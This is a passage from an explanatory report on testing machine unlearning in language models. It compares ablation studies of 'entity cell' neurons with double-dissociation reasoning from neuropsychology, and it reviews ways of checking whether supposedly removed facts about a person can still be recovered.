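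As Bullinaria made the networks more distributed, the double dissociations always turned into single ones. Items that followed a general rule survived damage better than exceptions, because training on each of them had also strengthened the others. Items that appeared more often in training also survived better. He found that avoiding the misleading effects of small network size could take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

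Language models are much larger than these networks, but a fact in a large model is still vulnerable if a few units contribute most of what the model needs to produce it. The neuron that Yona and colleagues tied to Barack Obama suggests that this can happen even in a model with 7 billion weights.

Bullinaria and Chater also describe a case in which a tester would miss real modules. In their example, a network has 100 units for long multiplication, another 100 for long division and 200 that serve both. A large random lesion would almost certainly damage both modules, so the network would show no double dissociation. The absence of a double dissociation after untargeted damage is therefore weak evidence that the facts about two people share storage.

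### Plaut's double dissociation

In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut reported a double dissociation that seemed to contradict these results. He was modeling a reading disorder in which patients may read "forest" as "tree". One patient, CAV, had read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while another, PW, had read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly.

Plaut's network learned to map the letters of 40 words to meaning features, and those features to pronunciation. A direct pathway produced a first approximation of the meaning, which a feedback loop through "clean-up" units then refined. Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the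 reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

The network used both pathways for every word. But Plaut had given concrete words more meaning features, so they benefited more from the clean-up loop, while abstract words depended more on the direct pathway.

Bullinaria argues that his results and Plaut's are consistent. The networks in which double dissociations disappeared had a single pathway, so damage anywhere had much the same effect. Plaut's had two pathways with different functions, and damage to each had the kind of effect Bullinaria's account predicts. In his view, they disagree only about whether to call the pathways modules. Even if we do, one module produces a first guess and the other refines it, and neither is a store of abstract or concrete words.

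This explanation doesn't cover everything Plaut found. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage to either of his pathways could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. This may be partly because each of his hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. It had 51 letter units connected to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to each other. The network learned 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the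 connections among the meaning units, nearly all copies did worse on concrete words.

The replication shows that damage to a single set of connections can produce opposite deficits, but it used a lenient standard. It counted a copy as worse on concrete words if its outputs for them were further from the correct meanings than its outputs for abstract words, however small the difference. This standard is closer to DD1, which compares tasks within each copy, than to DD2.

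In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan give an example that does have the DD2 pattern. They trained one kind of network to form English past tenses. The intact network got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples, it learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. The second deficit came from altered training examples, with no damage to the network. Some unlearning methods also train a model on altered answers, so they could cause a selective failure in a similar way.

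### Why the result still counts as evidence

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked what anyone could learn about a system from its failures, even with unlimited patients. He represented each theory of the mind as a diagram of parts and connections. If damage to a part always abolishes every ability that depends on it, patterns of failure can distinguish many diagrams, but not some that differ only in redundant structure.

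Partial damage makes the problem much harder, because a damaged part may still manage easy tasks but not difficult ones. In Glymour's example, two modules both help to recognize rectangles and ovals, but one is better with rectangles and the other with ovals. Slight damage to the module that is better with rectangles stops the system from recognizing ovals, and slight damage to the other stops it from recognizing rectangles. Glymour shows that, under this assumption, researchers can't tell even very simple diagrams apart unless they already know how well each part must work for each task. Nobody knows this for a language model's facts about Marrow and Lunde.

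Davies accepts that no reliable method exists for discovering a system's structure from its failures, but he denies that neuropsychology needs one. Critics have published papers with titles such as *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, and he points out that nobody writes a paper called "Reaction times don't mean much". No evidence in science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. A double dissociation only has to raise the probability of one explanation relative to another. Chater, whose position is similar, rejects the general rule but accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

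Davies uses Bayes' theorem to describe how the evidence changes the odds. For two people's facts, it becomes

odds of separate storage after the test = odds before the test × (chance of a crossover if storage is separate / chance of a crossover if storage is shared)

He takes an estimate for a shared system from an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and only one did the reverse. If you picked two copies at random, the chance of getting one of each would be

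2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

A crossover is therefore possible in a shared system, though very unlikely in this network. Its rarity alone doesn't favor separate storage, because we would also need to know how often equal random damage produces a crossover in a network with separate pathways. Davies does not have a figure for that. The imbalance between 126 and 1 is also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow expected a system with separate pathways to show the two kinds of loss more evenly.

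Unlike the damage in this experiment, the damage from unlearning isn't random. Gradient difference, for example, optimizes for a selective failure, and the toy model shows that it could produce one even if both people's facts depended on all the same weights. A crossover might then be likely whether storage is separate or shared. If its chance were 90% with separate storage and 60% with shared storage, the ratio would be 1.5, so even odds would shift only to 3 to 2 in favor of separate storage.

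Damage that nobody had optimized to be selective would give stronger evidence about storage. But in a large model, such damage may rarely remove one person's facts and leave another's intact. The better a method is at selective removal, the less we can learn from its success about how the model stored the facts.

Davies also defends the view that a double dissociation carries more weight if the two lesions are in different places, as Teuber originally required. In a model, this would mean that the two removals changed different weights. That would be useful evidence but not proof of separate storage, because Plaut's lesions were also in different places, and his network used both places for all its words.

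### What a crossover supports for two people

Glymour's analysis allows the more modest conclusion that if a system shows a double dissociation, some part of it matters for one task and a different part matters for the other. Each part may still be necessary for both tasks. Even that conclusion assumes that each part can fail in only one way, which wasn't true of the circuit's gates.

The crossed test does show that the developer can make the model fail on questions about Marrow without making it fail on questions about Lunde, and can also do the reverse. This matters when Marrow asks for removal, because the model needn't lose the facts about a similar scientist to lose the facts about her. The result also counts against applying Lashley's view, that related memories are lost together or not at all, to these two people in this model.

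The crossed test measures only which questions each copy answers correctly. Two copies could pass it with all their facts intact if only their name neurons were disabled, so the result doesn't show that the model stored the two people's facts separately or that either removal erased anything.

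## Judging an ablation claim: single neurons tied to single people

Yona and colleagues report finding name neurons of this kind in real models. They call them entity cells, by analogy with the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience. The grandmother cell began as a joke. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who erased a patient's memory of his mother by deleting one brain cell. The clearest example in Yona and colleagues' study is the Obama neuron described earlier. Its effect is large, but the study's conclusions depend on details that are partly in the appendices.

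### How the study found its neurons

Yona and colleagues searched for entity cells in seven models from five families. They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The entities were 48 people (including Thor and King Arthur), 82 places, six organizations and 64 others, mostly films and other titles.

For each entity, they gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded that neuron's average over 399 unrelated prompts. Then they ranked the neurons by

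stability = (average z-score)² / standard deviation of the z-scores

A neuron scored highly if its response to the name was strong and stayed about the same whatever else the prompt contained. The top-scoring neuron became the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

The appendix lists 100 attributes for these prompts, but according to the limitations section, each entity had only two prompts. With two prompts, a neuron can get a high score by luck. If its z-scores are 9 and 11, the average is 10, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 100. A neuron with z-scores of 4.0 and 4.1 responds less than half as strongly but scores 328, because its two z-scores are so close. Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million neurons, so some will have nearly equal z-scores by chance.

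Luck can't explain the best examples, though. The same neuron ranked first for most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama". One neuron was also the top candidate for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and another for "Paris" in several languages and scripts. These neurons must respond to more than a particular string of letters.

Some of these neurons may still respond to a word rather than an entity. In the study's list, Japan has the same top neuron as the Empire of Japan, Madrid the same as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy the same as Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where Yona and colleagues measured the activations. A shared last word doesn't always lead to a shared neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. The obvious check for Obama's neuron would be to test whether it also responds to Michelle Obama.

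### What happened when they altered a neuron

In the ablation experiment, Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. The scores given earlier, 0.123 for Obama and 0.996 for Trump, are for a factor of −3. The score depends on the log-probability of the right answers, not the percentage of facts the model gets right, and its lower reference point is the average result when unfamiliar names replace Obama's. At 0.123, the right answers had become almost as improbable as they would be for an unfamiliar name, although the model still wrote fluently.

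They then ablated the candidate neuron for each of the 200 entities. In 131 cases, the neuron passed their filter, which required a substantial loss specific to that entity and no general collapse. Of the 48 people, 26 passed, including Abraham Lincoln and Michael Jackson. George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali did not.

The injection experiment reversed the procedure. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of the X, they inserted the average vector for entities in general, then set one neuron to the activation it has when the name is present, or to an amplified version of it. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable tokens.

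Given the real names, the model got 109 of 262 questions right by this standard. With an X in place of the name and the right neuron, it recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, it recovered two (1.8%).

The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine amplification factors, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity. But if each factor had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one of the nine would succeed only about 15% of the time.

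### Why the result suggests access loss

The two experiments together suggest that the neuron connects a name to facts stored elsewhere. The question about X contains no information about Obama, and his neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream for every question. If that vector leads to his wife's name for one question and his birthplace for another, later layers must select the answer using links in their own weights. The neuron's position in layer 2, counting from 0, fits this account, because Geva and colleagues found that models extract attributes in the upper layers.

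The ablation would then be a case of access loss. Yona and colleagues interpret their results similarly, describing entity cells as access points to factual circuits spread through the model. Even disabling the neuron permanently would only close one route to the facts.

Alternatively, the neuron may carry some of the facts itself. In Beckmann's simplified account, the Jordan neuron writes his sport and his team directly into the stream. If an entity cell did this, injecting its vector would supply the facts along with the identity, and deleting the neuron's weights would erase them. One vector could plausibly carry a few attributes, but hardly everything a model knows about a former president. Questions that describe Obama without naming him would help decide between the two accounts, as long as the description doesn't activate the same neuron.

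### Applying the rules of dissociation

The comparison between Obama and Trump is a single dissociation. The study also lists a neuron for Trump, in layer 1, that passed the filter. But Yona and colleagues don't report how well the model recalled facts about Obama when they ablated Trump's neuron, so we can't tell whether the results meet DD2.

They had already located 200 neurons and collected questions about 200 entities, enough to test every neuron against every entity and fill a table of 40,000 results. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used such a table for its 46 tasks, covering all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. A similar table for entities would show whether ablating the neuron for one president harms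 recall of the others.

Trump is also the only control person that Yona and colleagues name. He is a reasonable match for Obama in fame and occupation, but a single control gives no standard deviation, so we can't use the t-test that compares one person with a group. Even if the two men's facts were equally fragile, Obama would lose more than Trump half the time. If all 200 entities' facts were equally fragile, he would lose more than the other 199 only 0.5% of the time.

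The filter is harder to judge, because Yona and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their results section, a neuron passes based on the ablation, but in their methods section, the filter compares injecting the right neuron with injecting the wrong one or none. If they used the second version, the injection result would be partly circular, because they would have tested only neurons already selected for responding to injection. Responding to injection can't have been a strict requirement, though, because only 75 of the 131 neurons later met their criterion for successful injection. In the appendix, they add that being in an early layer counted toward passing, but they give no cutoff for a "substantial" loss.

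Both experiments also used the same two PopQA questions per entity. Yona and colleagues located the neurons with different prompts, which is good practice, but they didn't keep any questions back to test the neurons that passed. By contrast, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the important parts of a model from 1,000 examples of each task and measured the effect of ablating them on 200 others.

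Two questions are too few to show that a model has lost its knowledge of a person. Suppose ablating a neuron removes half of what the model knows about someone. There is a 25% chance that two randomly chosen facts will both be in the missing half, which would make the person seem completely forgotten. With ten facts, the chance is about 0.1%. Different questions may also depend on different neurons. For the typical task and model that Li and Subramani tested, less than 5% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the examples.

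Many of the entities had fewer than two usable questions. The 109 correct answers concern 79 entities, so at most 30 of these had two. The other 52 entities that passed the filter had none. Ablation made the right answers for these 52 less probable, but those answers weren't among the model's five best guesses beforehand.

### Zero, mean, resampled and negative ablation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the neuron's normal activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt. Negative ablation, which Yona and colleagues used, reverses its sign.

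*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and the part that varies from prompt to prompt, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. If later layers depend on a neuron's average output, setting the neuron to zero may disrupt answers about everyone. The two methods should give similar results for a neuron that is nearly inactive except when Obama's name appears.

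Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They worked with pairs of true and false statements, but the calculation also applies to a pair of names. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for Obama and 0 for Trump, with a midpoint of 5. Then

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new activation) / (activation for Trump − activation for Obama)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation at its value for Obama, and a dose of −1 changes it to the value it would have for Trump. The table shows the dose for each method. The values for the mean and the resampled activation are invented.

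| Method | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 10 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | 1 | −0.8 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 |
| Multiplication by −3 | −30 | −7 |

The first three ablations have about the same effect as signaling to the model that the name is not Obama's. Multiplying by −3 changes the stream much more. The neuron normally adds 10 times its output vector to the stream, but now subtracts 30 times that vector. Only 10 of this change of 40 comes from removing the usual signal. The other 30 is a new signal in the opposite direction, which could cancel information about Obama that reached the stream by another route. Ahmad and colleagues compare doses beyond −1 to steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream to push a model toward or away from some behavior.

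This makes 0.123 a poor estimate of how much the model normally depends on the neuron. The result at a multiplier of 0 would be a better estimate. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* separates the two effects when it tries to reverse artificial language disorders. One test removes a direction from the stream, another adds it with negative strength, and both use random directions as controls.

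Zero isn't neutral for every neuron, either. If the activation were 10 for Obama and 8 for Trump, setting it to zero would be a dose of −9. Ahmad and colleagues point out that with the standard methods the data, not the experimenter, determine the dose.

Multiplication also weakens the comparison with Trump. If the neuron's activation for Trump is 0, multiplying it by −3 leaves it at 0, and the model processes questions about him as before. His score of 0.996 confirms that the neuron hardly responds to his name. It doesn't show that facts about him could withstand the disturbance that disrupted facts about Obama, because that disturbance never reached them. To test this, the experimenter could fix the neuron at −30 for questions about both men. If recall of facts about Trump also collapsed, the signal would be generally harmful, and only the neuron's response to the name would be specific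 to Obama.

### Ablating random neurons

Ablating many other neurons might also cause a large loss. Yona and colleagues injected the wrong neurons as a control, but they don't report ablating random ones. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss for Obama any strong disturbance in layer 2 would have caused.

The size of an ablation is a poor guide to its severity. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed 1% of a model's weights, chosen because they mattered in several languages, and perplexity rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million. Roll and colleagues ablated a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights and found no detectable language symptoms. The important comparison is therefore with ablating other neurons that could have done similar damage.

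*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) drew its random neurons from the same layers and modules as the neurons under study, and also tried neurons with unusually large weights. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) chose random features that activate similarly to the target features. Matching on activation is essential when the ablation multiplies a neuron's activation. A random neuron that does not activate on Obama's name would be useless as a control, because multiplying its activation by −3 would have no effect.

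Five random neurons would not be enough for comparison. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared its selected edits with five random ones and found that in some settings the selected edit did no better than the random range. An edit no different from the five random ones would still have a one-in-six chance of beating them all. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used 320 random sets of neurons. At the end of training, ablating the chosen neurons did more damage than ablating any of the random sets for only 8 of 16 concepts. A few random sets included neurons that the model depended on heavily, and a small sample could easily have missed those sets.

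Comparing the chosen neuron with random neurons shows whether it matters, but not whether it matters only for one person. Li and Subramani found that ablating the attention heads and whole MLP blocks they had identified for a task usually did more harm than ablating random ones. But ablating the set for a different task did almost as much harm, with a difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they had identified the components. For sets of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. A crossed table of entities would show which of these cases Obama's neuron resembles.

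### Other models

Further training to follow instructions rarely changed an entity's top neuron. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron as in the base model, and 123 neurons passed the filter.

The results were weaker in Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same developer. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues instead presented London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. Because they chose this pair for its result, it is weaker evidence than a pair chosen beforehand would be.

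In the other four models, far fewer neurons passed the filter, and injection often failed even for those that did. The last column of the table shows how often the top neuron stayed the same when the form of a name changed.

| Model | Passed the filter, of 200 | Succeeded in injection | Same neuron for other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
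| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

OLMo-7B had the best injection results of the four models, but ablating the target's neuron also lowered recall for the control, so the result isn't even a clean single dissociation. A claim about entity cells therefore has to be specific to a model. Finding an entity cell for Obama in Qwen2.5-7B is also little reason to expect one for Edda Marrow, who is much less famous, in that model or any other.

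### Self-repair

A model may use a neuron even if ablating it has no effect, because other parts of the model can make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied example in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it must name the recipient, Mary. Three attention heads normally contribute much of the model's preference for the correct name. That name's raw score normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A tester who ablated only the three main heads would greatly underestimate their importance and might overlook the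 backups.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups don't switch on in response to damage. In their experiments, some neurons already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and ablation releases this opposition. Between doses of 1 and −1, they found that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows an approximately straight line:

contribution = baseline + g × dose

If g is negative, the component opposes the main signal and helps more as that signal weakens. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 52 behaved like this, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 showed no reliable relationship. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one neuron's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the dose fell. All these experiments used true-or-false judgments, so they don't show how often this happens when a model recalls facts about a person.

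Similar opposition occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, and the correction is stronger when the earlier layer's contribution is stronger. They suggest that this helps to explain why steering often requires extreme amplification. It could also be one reason why Yona and colleagues tried injection strengths as high as 200 times normal, though they did not test this.

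Self-repair is a problem for subtractivity, the assumption that damage only takes something away. Davies's version allows for backups that existed before the damage, but researchers running an ablation study usually also assume that everything except the ablated part continues to work as before. With self-repair, other components change their output, so the observed loss combines the effect of the missing neuron with the response of the rest of the model.

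A backup can hide an ablation's effect or create a misleading contrast. If the model had a backup for George Washington's neuron but not for Obama's, ablating each man's neuron would produce amnesia only for Obama. Washington's neuron failed the filter in Qwen2.5-7B, and the published results don't show whether the model lacks a neuron specific to him or has a backup route. Conversely, a multiplier of −3 may overwhelm a backup that would have preserved recall after zero ablation, making the model appear to depend on one neuron more than it does.

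Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating the main components, then ablating each remaining component in turn and measuring how much larger its effect is than in the intact model. Their method ranked a known backup head above an unrelated head 94% of the time. This fell to about 40% when they started from 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the main set for damage and depth, so the method was detecting backups for those particular heads and not a general response to damage. To apply it to Washington, researchers would ablate his candidate neuron first, then search for other neurons that have become important only for questions about him.

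## Asking for the same facts by other routes

When a model fails direct questions about Edda Marrow, a tester can ask for the same facts in other ways without changing the weights. If the model gives a fact in response to a reworded question, a photograph or a request to guess, it probably still has that fact, and the removal blocked only some of the routes to it. Psychologists have long used this approach with patients who seem to have lost knowledge.

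### Patients who know more than they can report

People with prosopagnosia can't recognize familiar faces, although they may see well enough to describe them. Some show covert recognition. When a tester shows them a famous face and reads out several names, their skin conducts electricity slightly better, a sign of arousal, when they hear the right name, yet they choose that name no more often than chance. Some also learn to pair a face with its true name faster than with someone else's.

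Kent Cochrane, known as KC, developed severe amnesia after a motorcycle accident. Researchers tested him on names and words that had entered public use at different times in the twentieth century. He had trouble mainly with the more recent ones, but he scored better when the researchers told him to guess. Some of the knowledge he seemed to have lost was therefore still available to him.

In 1979, Warrington and Shallice proposed criteria for telling lost knowledge from lost access. A patient who has lost the knowledge should fail the same items every time, even with hints. They should do worst on rare items, and they should lose details before general knowledge, as patients with semantic dementia do. A patient who has lost only access should fail an item one day and manage it the next, and hints should help. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* links the first pattern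 to semantic dementia, which destroys the neurons that hold the knowledge, and the second to semantic aphasia, which usually follows a stroke. In semantic aphasia the knowledge survives, but the patient can't reliably find the part a task requires.

The classic test for an access problem repeats a few related items, so that the right answer on one trial is a wrong option on the next. Patients with an access problem often get worse as the test goes on, failing items they chose correctly minutes earlier. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, gave this test to 13 people with semantic aphasia and eight with Wernicke's aphasia, which mainly impairs the understanding of speech. Those with Wernicke's aphasia improved at first, as if repetition helped them get from the words to their meanings. In both groups,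 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex got worse with repetition, because they had trouble choosing between competing items. "Access loss" can therefore mean that a word fails to bring up the knowledge, or that the knowledge comes up but the patient can't select it.

Critics doubt that the criteria separate access from storage. *On the Distinction Between Deficits of Access and Deficits of Storage* (1993) argues that any criteria depend on a theory of how storage and access work, and that the reported evidence was far from compelling. A patient can also have both problems. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who consistently failed certain items. They could name other items from photographs shown for 300 milliseconds, but did much worse at 20 milliseconds.

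Consistent failure is even weaker evidence that facts were erased when the subject is a model. A model that always picks the most probable next token gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, whatever the reason for its failure. A disabled name neuron would cause failures just as consistent as those from erased facts, so the tester learns more by asking for the facts by another route than by repeating the question.

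### Nine routes

| Route | Example | A correct answer suggests | A failure may only mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "In which city was Edda Marrow born?" | The removal depends on the wording | The method blocks any question with her name |
| Reversed question | "Who founded Northlight?" | The link from the company to her survives | The model never learned the link in this direction |
| Description without the name | "Where was Northlight's founder born?" | The facts survive without her name as a cue | The description doesn't identify her for the model |
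| Multi-step question | "Who is Tomas Hale's mother-in-law?" | The model still has the facts in between | The model can't combine the steps |
| Another language | Her birthplace, asked in Norwegian | The removal was limited to one language | The model never knew the fact in Norwegian |
| Image | A photograph of her, with "Where was this person born?" | Her face still leads to the facts | The model never linked her face to them |
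| Repeated sampling | The same question 50 times | The right answer is still more probable than a guess | The right answer is too improbable to turn up |
| Forced choice | Bergen, Stavanger, Tromsø or Trondheim? | The model can pick out a fact it doesn't state | The model has learned to avoid the right option |
| Internal readout | Predicting her birthplace from the activations | The activations carry information about it | The information is in another layer or form |

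Many of these failures would also occur in an unaltered model. Models often can't answer a reversed question about a fact they state easily in the usual direction. The tester should therefore ask the original model every question first and keep only those it answers correctly.

One sound success is enough to refute erasure, but failures can't establish it, however many there are, because another route might still work. A success doesn't always break the rule for a particular removal, though. Under the rule suggested earlier for Marrow, the model is still allowed to say where Northlight's founder was born, even though that answer would refute a claim of erasure.

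### Describing a person without the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) presents a large test of the third route. Each question describes a person without naming them and offers four other facts, one of which is about the same person. For example, the description might be of the founder of the Boring Company, and the correct option might be that the person provided the initial idea and money for SolarCity. To connect the two by recalling the person, the model has to identify Elon Musk from the description and then recall his role in SolarCity.

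The test has 7,074 questions about 481 people in technology, tennis and acting, half of them about very well-known people and half about obscure ones. Maharjan and Liu took the facts from a Wikipedia snapshot of January 2023 and checked by hand that each description fits only one person. They then removed several shortcuts to the answer. They replaced names and gendered pronouns with "the subject", and chose people for the wrong options who were of the same gender, similar fame and roughly the same generation (within 25 years). With these changes, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on questions about famous actors fell from 57% in the first version of the test to 44% in the last.

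Even without unlearning, questions that describe a person are harder to answer than questions that name them. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 78% of the questions about obscure actors when they included the actor's name, and 57% when they did not. Maharjan and Liu therefore limited the unlearning experiment to questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying the person.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn Musk, using 300 question-and-answer pairs that named him. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, the last two with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained material. For each method, they chose the version with the highest prediction error on the forget set among those that no longer produced Musk's name when asked directly and had a perplexity below 100 on general material. The original models'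 perplexity was about 5, so this limit allowed a lot of damage.

| Model and method | Correct on Musk | Correct on retained people | Reasoning names Musk | General perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 13.1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 68.8% | 73.7% | 89.6% | 11.6 |
| Qwen, NPO | 64.9% | 75.8% | 92.2% | 34.2 |
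| Llama, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% | 0% | 57.5 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 40.0% | 52.0% | 2.5% | 27.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 35.0% | 36.5% | 36.4% | 82.3 |

If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and so gets 25% of those questions right, the share of questions it can really answer is

(accuracy − 25) / 75

For Qwen, this gives 45% to 58% on Musk and 65% to 69% on the retained people. The model can still connect many facts about Musk, which is good evidence against erasure. It has also lost about a third of its ability on the retained people, so much of the apparent forgetting is general damage. After gradient difference, the raw scores for Musk and the retained people differ by only 5 points.

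Even that gap may be chance. The percentages for Qwen are consistent with 77 questions about Musk and just under 100 about the retained people. With so few questions, only the 18-point gap after gradient ascent is clearly too large to be chance. The real uncertainty is greater, because the test makes a question from every ordered pair of facts, so the questions aren't independent. Ten facts about Musk would make 90 questions, and each fact would appear in 18 of them, so a model that lost one fact could fail 18 questions.

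The scores for Llama can't support a claim of erasure. After NPO, the model did almost as badly on the retained people as on Musk. After gradient ascent, its perplexity on direct questions about retained material rose from about 3 to about 3 million. A model in that state may fail to name Musk because it can hardly produce coherent text.

Maharjan and Liu conclude that Qwen's direct recall was gone while its indirect knowledge survived, but the direct test also has problems. The overlap between Qwen's direct answers and the correct answers fell only from 0.31 to 0.27 after gradient ascent and 0.28 after gradient difference. NPO reduced it to 0.11, but overlap on retained questions fell just as sharply, from 0.27 to 0.10.

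How often Qwen named Musk also needs careful interpretation, because the prompt told the model to work out which real person the question described and to guess if unsure. His name counted wherever it appeared in the reasoning, even if the model went on to reject it. A useful control would be how often the altered model named Musk when the description fitted another technology founder. Maharjan and Liu also took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%. The name probably helps the model get from one fact to the other, though the extra instruction may also have made the task harder.

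Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen with other people. For well-known tennis players and actors, the person's name still appeared in the reasoning about three quarters of the time, but accuracy was 79% for the tennis players and only 37% for the actors. For the obscure people, the name never appeared, yet the model still chose the right option 60% to 90% of the time. They attribute this to direct links between the facts. Another possible explanation is that two facts about one person sound alike because they concern the same kind of software or the same tournament.

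### Questions with several steps

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared single-step questions with six kinds of multi-step question, on three models and six unlearning methods. In one example, a model that has supposedly forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France has to name the continent where he held citizenship. They scored each kind of question by the share of the original accuracy that the removal destroyed:

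forget quality = 1 − accuracy after / accuracy before

The table gives this score for NPO as a percentage. A chain goes from one fact to the next, as in the Louis Joseph example. Backward reasoning infers that a premise is false because its consequence is false. Elimination rules out alternatives, as in "Ruth Marrow has two children, and one is Per. Who is the other?"

| Model | Single step | Chain | Backward reasoning | Elimination |
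|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 61 | 27 | 31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28 | 25 | 52 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59 | 66 | 42 | 16 |

A tester who used only single-step and chained questions would have badly overestimated how much had been removed from Llama. But no one kind of question detects remaining knowledge best for every unlearning method. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words removed 71% of Llama's accuracy on elimination questions, while its accuracy on backward reasoning rose.

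Low scores here don't necessarily mean that the fact survived. Suppose a model answers 90% of elimination questions correctly before the removal, and a model that had never learned the facts would get 30% by guessing. Perfect removal would lower accuracy only to 30%, for a score of 67%. A question about a continent is also much easier to guess than one about a country, especially if the person's name sounds French. High scores can mislead too, because the model may have lost the ability to reason. One method, PALU, halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test. The tester should therefore ask about the second step on its own (which continent France is in) and ask the same kinds of question about control people.

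Qian and colleagues worked mainly in English and left open whether questions in other languages would recover more. For Marrow, Norwegian would be the obvious language to try, if the original model could answer in it.

### Pictures in place of names

A tester can identify the person with a photograph instead of a name and keep the rest of the question the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, using models that accept both text and images. They chose 250 targets, including people, landmarks and films, that the models recognized by both name and picture before unlearning. For each of 11,906 facts, they used two versions of the question, one with the target's name and one with a picture. The test pictures were different from those used in unlearning.

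The table shows accuracy before and after NPO with full retraining of Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column is the drop in accuracy on target facts minus the drop on retained facts.

| Unlearned with | Asked with | Target facts | Retained facts | Extra loss on targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Name | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.3% → 67.4% | 20.4 points |
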